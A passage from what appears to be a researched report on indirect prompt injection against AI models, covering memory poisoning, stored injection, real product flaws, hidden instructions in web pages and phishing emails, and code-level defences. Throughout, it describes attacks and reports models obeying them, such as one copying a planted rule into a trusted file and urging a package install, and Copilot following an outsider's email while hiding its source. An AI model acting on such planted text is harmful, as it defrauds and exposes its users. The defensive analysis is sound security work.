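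GPT-5.2's score of 0% for the package is misleading because the model didn't identify the rule as hostile. In one example, it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package.

A saved rule stays saved even when the assistant refuses to follow it. Opus 4.7 recognised the credit card rule as a probable attack, ignored it and asked whether the user wanted to delete it. The rule was still there at the end of nine out of ten test sequences. Asking is sensible, because an assistant that deletes whatever it finds suspicious might delete something the user wrote. But until the user answers, the rule can affect a later session, perhaps one that runs a weaker model because the user has reached a usage limit.

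The credit card rule was also easier to recognise than a real attack might be. Opus 4.7 noted that it contradicted another rule in the workspace, which called for neutral advice about brands. Most people's notes probably contain nothing that would contradict a supplier's new account number.

Not every model is more likely to follow instructions from memory than from other sources. In Wang's tests, DeepSeek Chat never followed a hostile instruction that was already in memory, in 24 attempts, but followed one in a tool result all eight times. The reason isn't clear from Wang's data.

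### Files that the assistant wrote itself

An assistant can poison its own future work without any special memory feature, because it can save a file and read it again. SNU CompSec calls this stored indirect prompt injection. In its example, a user asks an assistant to summarise market news and save the notes in a report. The assistant fetches web pages and writes the report. If one of the pages contained hostile text, that text may be in the report, and the assistant may later trust it because it comes from the user's own computer.

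Saving text and reopening it later defeats some defences that work well within a session. These defences hide untrusted text from the main model and give the model a symbol that it can pass around but not read. A saved report has to contain the actual words, because people and other programs need to read it. When the assistant reopens the report, the defence has no record that the words came from the web. SNU CompSec's DualView keeps tracking untrusted text after the assistant saves it.

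Websites have had a similar problem for years. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker posts hostile code that the site saves and later sends to other visitors, whose browsers run it even if the attacker is no longer present. Gadgil and colleagues draw this comparison, as do Xie and colleagues.

An assistant's own output can make a hostile rule more convincing. In one set of ten trials, Haiku 4.5 followed the rule about the security key 60% of the time in the first session and 100% of the time in a later one. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the code from the first session, which was still in the project and made the rule look like normal practice.

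Something similar could happen with the supplier. Suppose the assistant copies the new account number from the thread into the company's list of suppliers. When the next invoice arrives, the assistant checks its account number against the list and finds a match. It appears to have two sources for the number, but both come from the same email.

### Limits on what an assistant may save

The simplest limit is an instruction in the system prompt not to save anything that outside text asks the assistant to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a basic version did little for GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of false memories about the user's preferences and similar matters. A version they refined automatically against attacks cut the rate to 0.0% for GPT-5.4 and 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. When they let the attacker adapt to the new instructions, Kimi K2.6's rate rose to 64.6%, while Claude Sonnet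 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero. The models could still save things when users directly asked, so the instructions hadn't just disabled memory.

Dash and colleagues recommend precise rules about what an assistant may save, citing OpenClaw's lower rates. Their comparison of OpenClaw and Hermes only partly supports this, because the two also differ in how they retrieve memories.

Software can enforce limits more reliably. Das and colleagues tested four defences that don't depend on the model recognising an attack, and measured how many ordinary tasks the assistant could still do. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable records, after 100 ordinary sessions. The last column averages seven kinds of task.

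| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Save only the user's messages | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing from a session in which the assistant has read mail | 5% | 71% |
| Limit each saved passage to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Label notes by origin and block sending when an untrusted one is in use | 0% | 71% |

Success fell much more on some tasks than it did on average. When the application saved only the user's messages, the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. When the application saved nothing from sessions with mail, the assistant couldn't do any task that depended on remembering such a session.

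Saving only the user's messages would keep the supplier's new account number out of memory, but it would also leave out the delivery date and anything else useful in the thread. The account number could still be saved if the user pastes the supplier's email into a message, because the application would probably treat the pasted text as the user's own words.

The 80-character limit works by separating an instruction from the condition that triggers it. A short enough attack can get around it, and a bank account number fits easily into 80 characters. With an explicit list, the limit made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attacks still succeeded 85% of the time.

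### Origin labels

An application can save a note without trusting it by labelling the note with its source. *MemPoison* (2026) gives some reason to record the source. Across ten assistants with no defences, poisoned memories pushed answers towards the attacker's goal 55–67% of the time, and did so more often when they entered through tool results or other agents than through the user's input.

Das and colleagues' labels follow four rules:

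- A session becomes untrusted as soon as the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves an untrusted note.
- It stays untrusted until it ends.
- Any note saved in an untrusted session gets an untrusted label.
- The application blocks tools that send information out during an untrusted session.

The researchers proved that these rules stop the Trojan Hippo attack, which has to send a message from a trusted session while the planted note is in use. The assistant saved that note after reading the inbox, so the note is labeled untrusted, and retrieving it makes the session untrusted too. The attack therefore fails whatever the model does. In the tests, it never succeeded with any memory design.

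The proof assumes that the labels always follow the text, so it doesn't cover an assistant that passes untrusted content into a note with a trusted label. An email assistant also loses much of its usefulness, because it can no longer read a message and reply to it in the same session unless a person steps in.

This kind of block might be about right for the supplier's payment if the application treated payments like outgoing messages. The assistant could still save the new account number, but it couldn't pay that account based on the note alone. Blocking the reply about the delivery date as well would be much harder to justify. Dash and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a less drastic use of labels, in which the application gives untrusted notes less weight or sets them aside.

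### User review and expiry

Users can't correct a false note if they don't know about it. Zhang and colleagues tested having the user ask, in the original request, what the assistant had checked and done. This reduced MemGhost's full success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% for GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory 67.9% of the time, so most of its improvement came from revealing the attack to the user. The user would then have to read the answer, realise that something was wrong and delete the note. Someone told that the assistant had "saved the supplier's new account details" might be pleased rather than suspicious. The question also doesn't help when the assistant checks mail on a schedule and nobody is there to ask it.

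An application could instead ask the user for approval before it saves or uses a sensitive note. *PerMIT* (2026) combines a confirmation step with labels that mark notes from email as untrusted. The confirmation would be more useful if it showed the original message beside the note, so the user could see that the account number came from an email and not from the company's records.

There is less evidence for expiry. Das and colleagues' sliding-window design includes a crude form of it, because the oldest text drops out when the window is full, but the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded after 100 sessions. A fixed expiry period would limit how long a forgotten note could do harm. But it would have to be short to protect the supplier's next payment, which may be only weeks away, and applying it to every note would also delete preferences the user expects the assistant to remember for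 years.

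## What has been seen outside the laboratory?

In the experiments on trusted senders and on memory, researchers wrote the hostile messages themselves and usually aimed them at assistants they had set up. Outside the laboratory, there is good evidence of many weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated in real products and of many attempts by real attackers, but much less evidence of harm.

### Weaknesses in real products

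EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that an outsider could steal confidential data by sending an employee one email. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question later. Copilot then retrieved the outsider's email along with internal files, put them in the same context, and followed the email's instructions using the employee's access. Its answer did not show that it had used an outside email.

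The security company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public announcement in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their paper's subtitle. The attack worked on a real product, but it had no known victims.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. These scores rate what a flaw would let an attacker do, so a high score isn't evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

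The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If a user had connected the tool to Gmail, a stranger's email could make it collect sensitive data from the inbox and send it out. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

The third case involves memory. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* is a security researcher's account of several flaws in Copilot, catalogued together as CVE-2026-24299. A stranger could put text in a document that, when the user opened or uploaded it, added entries to Copilot's long-term memory. Copilot then treated those entries as the user's own preferences in later conversations. In a harmless demonstration, a false memory made Copilot answer English questions in Mandarin. In a more serious one, it made Copilot leak passwords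 that the user typed later.

Microsoft fixed the memory flaws in December 2025 and finished fixing the data leak in March 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's entry in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. CISA made that assessment two days after the entry was published, so it provides little evidence of what attackers did afterwards.

The researcher thinks Microsoft probably fixed the memory flaws by training the model further and blocking suspicious content. This would make the attack harder without giving Copilot a reliable way to tell the user's instructions from those in a document. Another flaw of the same type turned up in the personal version of Copilot. According to PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)*, a web page that Copilot summarised could put hostile guidance into its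 memory. Researchers reported the flaw in December 2025, and it became public in August 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it. The planted guidance reportedly survived a change of password, which makes sense because the attacker had never needed to log in.

### Injections on the public web

Real attempts are easiest to study on the web, because researchers can search public archives of it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in one such archive, Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches, but more than half were something else, such as tutorials about the subject. The other 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

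| Who put the injection there | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone supplying content, such as a job advert | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, such as someone leaving a comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Only the last two rows, about 19% of the injections, involve an outsider writing on somebody else's site, as a stranger would in the supplier thread. Many of the site operators were trying to control what AI systems did with their own pages. After adding results from two other search services, Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,000 injections meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 meant to reveal whether a visitor was an AI system, and 1,500 meant to improve somebody's reputation. The most common injection just told the model to return random numbers.

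In 5,200 trials, 13 models had to summarise pages containing injections. Smaller models obeyed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These low rates partly reflect how crude the injections were. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and nearly all openly told the model to abandon its task. But the researchers had searched for 3,963 phrases of that kind, so they would have missed most injections that read like ordinary business, such as a request to pay a supplier's new account.

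In April 2026, Google reported on a similar search of Common Crawl, in which the Gemini model sorted the matches and people then checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away, along with a few injections meant to steal data or delete a user's files. Most seemed to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking. Google saw few of the advanced methods that researchers had already published.

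The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts behind this figure, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also didn't give the size of the archive in each month. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots contain between two and three billion pages, and a larger snapshot would probably contain more injections even if the practice hadn't become more common. The archive leaves out most social media, where people have also seen injections.

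Other companies have found injections too. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers evidence that the security company Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. Google's findings are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of its filter.

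### Businesses that write to an assistant's memory

Some of the people trying to influence assistants are ordinary marketers. In February, Microsoft (2026) described links and "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request to summarize a page with a request to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies among the links in email traffic.

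The filled-in text reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so an assistant that ranks instructions by role gives it the user's authority. But the user only clicked a button and may never have read it. OpenAI's example of the pasted article raises the same problem, although in that case the user had a chance to see the text.

All 31 were legitimate businesses, in areas including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Free tools make it easy for a website to add these buttons.

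Microsoft counted prompts but gave no figures for how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the recommendation. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted recommendation is hypothetical.

Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site might extend that trust to strangers' comments on it. Microsoft didn't test this, but such a case would be trust inheritance. Similarly, if the packaging supplier put such a link in its newsletter, the company's assistant might save a note that the supplier is reliable and later give too much weight to a message from someone who has broken into the supplier's account.

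### Fraudulent email

Outsiders can search the web but not private inboxes, so most of the evidence about email comes from companies that filter it. Many of these companies sell protection against the attacks they report.

Until recently, most injections in email seem to have targeted security companies' own AI tools. According to Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, published in June 2026, almost all the injections the company had seen in real attacks were meant to make such tools classify a dangerous email as safe. A researcher told IT Brew they had seen a few dozen emails in one week that used hidden text this way, and added, "We did not see it work."

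An assistant that reads the inbox is a more useful target because it can forward messages and influence what the user pays attention to. In October 2026, security companies reported two campaigns aimed at such assistants.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email analysed by the security company Barracuda. The email looked like internal correspondence, with the same address in the sender and recipient fields. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. The reader saw an attachment and a password for opening it. The email also contained hidden text that could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary.

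Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, to its summary. This is very close to the supplier case, except that the assistant would only pass on the fraud and an employee would make the payment. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the other campaign, an invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails usually went to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000 from someone posing as a cybersecurity company. The sender also posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the target company, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. Invented replies made each email look like part of an existing conversation.

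An email contained hidden instructions for any email agent that read it to forward the message, with the invoice, to an accounts address at the same company. Forwarding an invoice is a routine task that many users would want an assistant to do. But the accounts department might then receive the invoice from its own financial controller's mailbox, which would give it more reason to trust the invoice than if a stranger had sent it.

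Sublime Security tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent describes no case in which an agent forwarded the email.

Fraudsters have already used invented email threads to deceive people. In September, Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign of more than a million emails to accounts departments. The sender posed as the chief executive of the recipient's company and asked for a payment of nearly $50,000. Each email included a fake invoice and a forwarded thread in which the executive appeared to discuss the invoice with ServiceNow, a software company.

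Those emails targeted people, but an assistant that sorts a department's mail would read the same invented thread. The thread could mislead it without containing any hidden instruction, and a prompt injection filter might not flag it. Counts of injections in email therefore leave out many messages that could fool an assistant.

They can also include messages that have nothing to do with assistants. Another Microsoft (2026) investigation searched email for invisible characters, which attackers can use to hide prompt injections. Matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026 because the sender of ordinary finance-themed phishing had used the characters to get past spam filters. The number of matches alone could have been mistaken for a wave of attacks on AI.

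### Confirmed losses

Neither Mascellino nor Trent identifies a company that lost money in the attacks on email assistants, and Microsoft doesn't report that any planted recommendation changed what anyone bought. These attacks are also recent, so there may have been little time for losses to become known. Addison (2026), of the security company Darktrace, still described prompt injection by email as a new category of risk in May.

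Losses could be more common than this suggests, because they would be hard to recognise. Embrace The Red notes that changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, according to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026. A company that found a false memory might therefore be unable to tell when it was added or which document it came from. With ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own monitoring could have missed the theft.

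If the company in the supplier case paid the thief, its investigators would find a fraudulent email and a payment that an employee had requested. They would probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud and might never ask whether the employee had read the email or only the assistant's summary of it.

Security vendors have a commercial reason to make prompt injection sound serious. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, which calls these attacks "fairly new", is an advertisement for protection against them. Vendors also mainly see their own customers' mail, and those customers may be larger or more attractive targets than most companies. When a vendor blocks an email, nobody finds out what the customer's assistant would have done with it.

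Even if only one recipient in 100,000 had paid in the campaign of a million emails, the thieves would have made about $500,000. The published figures on attacks against assistants are too incomplete to show whether those attacks succeed more or less often than that. Banks and insurers could collect better evidence by asking, after each fraudulent payment, whether an assistant had summarised the email, forwarded it or set up the payment.

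## What can the software around the model enforce?

A company can limit the damage from these attacks, even if it can't tell how often they succeed, by putting its rules in ordinary code that checks each action before it takes effect. For example, the code can block payments to unverified accounts even when the model follows instructions in a fraudulent email.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the "reference monitor" of the 1970s, a program that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. Attackers must be unable to tamper with it or bypass it, and it should be small enough for people to verify. Protection that relies on a model to recognise or resist hostile text has a poor record against determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues, cited in the same paper, attacked 12 published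 defences of this kind and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had found almost no successful attacks.

The simplest rule in code would block every change to payment details. Three other designs are more selective. They track where each piece of data came from and restrict only what the assistant does with data that outsiders could have written.

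### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an old method of labelling the data in a program and limiting where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to assistants in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

In its simplest form, every piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). If the software makes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, it works out the label of $z$ by joining theirs:

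$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the result untrusted. A summary of 50 emails has an untrusted label if a stranger wrote one of them.

A second label lists who may read each piece of data. When two pieces are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the user, the colleague in accounts and the supplier's contact may all read the supplier thread, but only the user and the colleague may read the company's cash forecast. A message that draws on both can't go to the supplier's contact.

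Before each tool call, the code checks these labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- An action with real consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if both the decision to take it and its details are trusted.
- A message goes out only if everyone who will receive it may read everything in it.

Nobody can tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so the software has to assume that all of them did. Everything the assistant does after opening the supplier thread therefore counts as untrusted, as with Das and colleagues' labels for saved notes. The first rule would then block even a payment that the user had specified in full.

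FIDES avoids this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that makes the decisions. It stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. If the task requires information from the text, the model can send a question to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in another untrusted variable.

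Sometimes the first model needs the answer before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then limit the quarantined model to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options, and show the first model its choice. Hostile text might still affect that choice, but it can't pass an instruction to the first model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. Without the policy, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary assistant. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded when it only hid untrusted text, and none succeeded when it also enforced the policy. Enforcing the policy on the ordinary assistant stopped every attack too, but made the assistant much less useful in most settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

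| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were by design. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy exists to prevent. Asking an assistant to deal with a supplier's email is a similar request.

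The count of zero leaves out a few attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded as successes against the systems with policies, and some of these could matter to a user. Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspection, for reasons such as the attack having changed only the wording of a text.

### The supplier thread with labels

Suppose the company trusts the sender field and treats the subject and body of every message as untrusted. A system like FIDES could deal with the thread as follows:

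1. The user's request is trusted, so the planning model starts with nothing untrusted in its context.
2. The mail tool returns the thread. The planning model sees the senders and dates, with a variable in place of each body.
3. It asks the quarantined model what the latest messages want, and offers a short list: confirm a delivery date, change bank details, or something else.
4. For the delivery date, it looks up the order in the company's own records and replies to the contact's address. The recipient and the date are both trusted. The decision to reply depended on the quarantined model's choice, so the policy has to allow choices from a short list to trigger this kind of reply.
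5. For the bank details, the quarantined model copies the new account number into a variable. The assistant can display the number to the user, because FIDES doesn't count an answer to the user as a consequential action.
6. If the planning model tries to put the same variable in the payment field, the code sees the untrusted label and refuses. The number can go in only if the user approves it.

The label means only that someone outside the company could have chosen the number, which is enough reason to ask. The number may still be correct, and a supplier who really had changed banks would get the same refusal.

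The policy can treat some outgoing messages less strictly than payments. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lets a tool send data out if either of the two rules holds. An assistant that had read the supplier's email directly could then still reply, as long as the reply contained nothing the supplier wasn't allowed to see.

### A plan written before the mail is opened

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues; posted 2025, published at SaTML 2026) separates planning from reading more than FIDES, whose planning model chooses each step as it goes. As *AutoDojo* (2026) describes CaMeL, a "privileged" model writes a whole program from the user's request alone. A quarantined model without tools extracts whatever the program needs from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each tool call against a policy on where the call's inputs came from.

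If a program is written before anyone opens an email, the email can't add a step to it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an assistant with no defence, and none of the kinds of attack it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. CaMeL's results look better than those of FIDES, but they come from o3, a later model than either of the two Costa and colleagues used to test FIDES.

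AgentDojo also suits a design with a fixed plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan after it has started. They wrote 60 longer tasks that each require such a change and include at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's notice that customers must log in before they pay. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected assistant did.

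"Deal with the supplier thread" is a task of this kind. A program written in advance could include a branch for delivery dates and another for bank details, but the model would have to anticipate everything a supplier might ask. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a harmless error, such as a missing piece of software, can break a fixed plan. The paper proposes letting the plan change during the task. A separate model would approve each change, and would see only a short structured description of it, never the text of the email. The paper reports no test of this proposal.

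### Labels on saved files

FIDES and CaMeL stop tracking untrusted text once the assistant saves it in a file, so neither stops stored injection. SNU CompSec's DualView deals with this by keeping two views of everything the assistant works with, including files, the command line, the network and other agents. HumanView contains the original data, while AgentView replaces any untrusted data with symbols. DualView sends each tool call to the appropriate view and updates the other one to match.

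If the assistant copies the new account number into the company's supplier list, the colleague in accounts sees the digits there, but the assistant sees only a symbol. The software still treats the number as something an outsider wrote, so the assistant can't mistake the list for a second source.

DualView is a plugin for OpenClaw that runs hooks around each tool call, so it works without changes to the tools or the assistant. In SNU CompSec's tests, it blocked every attack, including the stored ones. It scored 82.1 on PinchBench, a test of how well assistants do ordinary tasks, which SNU CompSec describes as close to the score without protection. If the colleague retypes the account number into an accounting system that DualView doesn't cover, tracking presumably stops and the number counts as the company's own data.

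### Wrong labels

All three designs need someone to decide first what is trusted. In their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company setting up a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues think that real deployments will get this labelling wrong, and that none of the systems they surveyed properly explains how to assign the first labels. Most of those systems trust whatever the user types, which is a mistake if the user has pasted in a stranger's email. The deployed form of FIDES trusts any data that nobody remembered to label.

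A correct label can also become wrong. If the company gets tired of approving routine requests and adds the supplier's contact to its trusted senders, the software will pay a thief who later takes over the contact's account. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a system that relies on a list of trusted websites and email contacts, and explicitly excludes attacks that compromise those sources.

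More detailed labels would help. Costa and colleagues' method also works with labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. When two pieces are combined, their lists are merged. The company could then accept a delivery date from anyone in the thread, but require an account number to come from data that only its own accounts department can change. An intruder in the contact's mailbox could still lie about a delivery.

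### False values in correct actions

A fixed plan determines which actions the assistant takes and in what order, but not the values used in them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes protecting the sequence of actions from protecting those values. If the plan is to find the account number in the latest message and then pay the invoice, a thief can redirect the payment without changing the plan, by sending a message that contains their own account number.

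A policy on where values come from can block this payment, as it does in the supplier example, but limiting the quarantined model to a certain type of answer can't, because a fraudulent account number has the same format as a genuine one. Seip and colleagues built test attacks around such values. They also argue that a single bit can be enough for an attack. If the plan asks the quarantined model whether accounts has approved the new bank details, a stranger's message only has to make it answer "yes".

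FIDES runs this risk when it reveals short answers to the planning model, if the policy lets those answers trigger important actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that Costa and colleagues left this feature off in their evaluation, so their results don't show how safe it is.

In Seip and colleagues' solution, a component that has never seen the email works out from trusted sources what the value should be, and ordinary code checks the value against that result. The email can make the check fail, but it can't make a false value pass. They built this into an assistant that operates a computer through the screen. On their adapted version of an existing benchmark, the assistant completed 86.2% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. A version of CaMeL made for computer use completed 18.5%.

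For the supplier's invoices, the obvious independent source to check against is the company's own record of the old account. An invoice with the old number would pass without anyone's approval. One with a new number would fail, even if the change was genuine, until somebody phoned the supplier and updated the record. The check would spare the user many routine questions but still ask about the new account.

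None of these rules applies to what the assistant tells the user. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and CaMeL's designers deliberately excluded harms of this kind from its scope. An assistant that passes on a false confirmation from the accounts department breaks no rule, even if an employee then makes the payment by hand.

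### What the user approves

When the code blocks an action, the usual fallback is to ask the user to approve it. That safeguard is only as good as the information in the question. In the coding demonstrations by Choi and colleagues, the assistant's explanation repeated the forged origin, so a user who read it carefully would have had more reason to approve.

They also found that Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, asked for confirmation before it clicked but didn't identify the button or give a reason. In the demonstration, the user wanted a summary of a product's reviews, and a planted review misled the assistant into clicking "Buy Now" to show more of them. The same attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives the elements on a page random names that an attacker can't guess in advance.

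An application could build the question from data that the model can't alter. For the supplier, it could show the address in the sender field, the old account number from the company's records, the new account number, and the sentence in the email that gave the new number. A forged approval from accounts wouldn't appear in the question, because the mail service would have no record of it. This wouldn't expose an intruder using the contact's real email account.

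How much a single approval permits also matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares two versions of an assistant that needs the user's approval to send a reply. In one, the approval covers the next message, whatever it contains. An injection can use it to send private data to the attacker, and the monitor then blocks the real reply because the approval has been used. In the other, the approval covers only the exact message that the user saw. Payments need the second kind, with each approval tied to one amount and one account number, because an approval for "the supplier's invoice" could end up paying someone else.

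Both Costa and colleagues and Seip and colleagues warn that users who get too many of these questions stop reading them. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest unsolved problem in this area is handling tasks in which untrusted text has to lead to a real action. Their example is an assistant that reads an email and adds the meeting it mentions to a calendar. No general account explains which of these tasks software can make safe without asking someone.

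### Attackers who know the rules

Most results for these systems come from fixed sets of attacks, and earlier defences also looked strong on tests of that kind. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested one system, Progent, against an attack designed to defeat it. Progent checks the name and details of every tool call against a list of permissions. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during a task, after seeing what the tools have returned. The attack targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised.

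They used three AgentDojo settings with eight user tasks each, and ran everything three times. The assistant was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table shows attack success rates, except in the last row.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
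| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed (average) | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect this was partly because their polite wording made the assistant itself less likely to obey, so the result may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Progent's developers got similar figures, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, when they tried adaptive attacks on GPT-4o.

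With the protection in place, the assistant completed far fewer of the user's tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The test is encouraging for Progent but provides little evidence about FIDES, CaMeL or DualView, which Narisetty and colleagues didn't attack. They also didn't try an attack that uses only actions the user has already permitted, such as changing the account number on a payment the user asked for.

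### What researchers have proved

A proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, but only within its assumptions. Costa and colleagues proved that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, meaning the assistant never copies secret data directly somewhere it shouldn't go. The property doesn't cover what an outsider can work out from the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant writes to the supplier only when the company's bank balance is above a certain level, the supplier learns something about the balance from whether an email arrives. A rule strict enough to prevent this would forbid nearly every outgoing message once the assistant had read anything secret. CaMeL has similar gaps, and its designers demonstrated two of them.

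In November 2026, Dongol published a different kind of guarantee, with proofs that a computer has checked. It compares the real assistant with an imaginary reference assistant, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Consider two possible values of a secret, such as two account balances. The pair counts as a leak if an attacker who sends the same emails in both cases can see a difference in what comes back. The assistant is "relatively secure" if

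$$\text{Leaks}(\text{assistant}) \subseteq \text{Leaks}(\text{reference})$$

so that injections reveal no distinctions that the task couldn't already have revealed.

This allows for disclosures that the user wanted. In one of Dongol's examples, a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar doesn't count as a new leak, since the attacker could have got it by asking for a meeting, but an injected instruction to include a password reset code does.

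Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence". If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, at or before the moment the assistant first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back, then every plan is relatively secure. The attacker may choose which text the model obeys and when, but each injection can make only one tool call, and the timing can't depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. The attacker sees the content and order of outgoing messages but not their timing. The theorem also assumes that:

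- trusted software runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change a step
- the model can reach tools and outside text only through the monitor
- outside text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed it
- a refused request has no effect that the attacker can see
- the attacker can't see the monitor's state or the assistant's internal steps
- a new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted text
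- the attacker can't write to any source that the plan treats as trusted

An assistant that carries notes from one session to the next violates the sixth assumption. The seventh fails if the plan trusts a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, or a supplier's mailbox that an intruder has broken into.

The fence would also stop the assistant from confirming the supplier's delivery date, because the assistant would lose the ability to send mail as soon as it opened the thread. The definition doesn't count this as a failure, since the reference assistant loses the same tool. Even a monitor that refused every request would pass. The definition can also allow too much to leak. If the task lets outsiders guess a secret and find out whether they were right, the assistant still counts as relatively secure when an injection makes it reveal the whole secret, because for any two possible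 values, some guess would have distinguished them.

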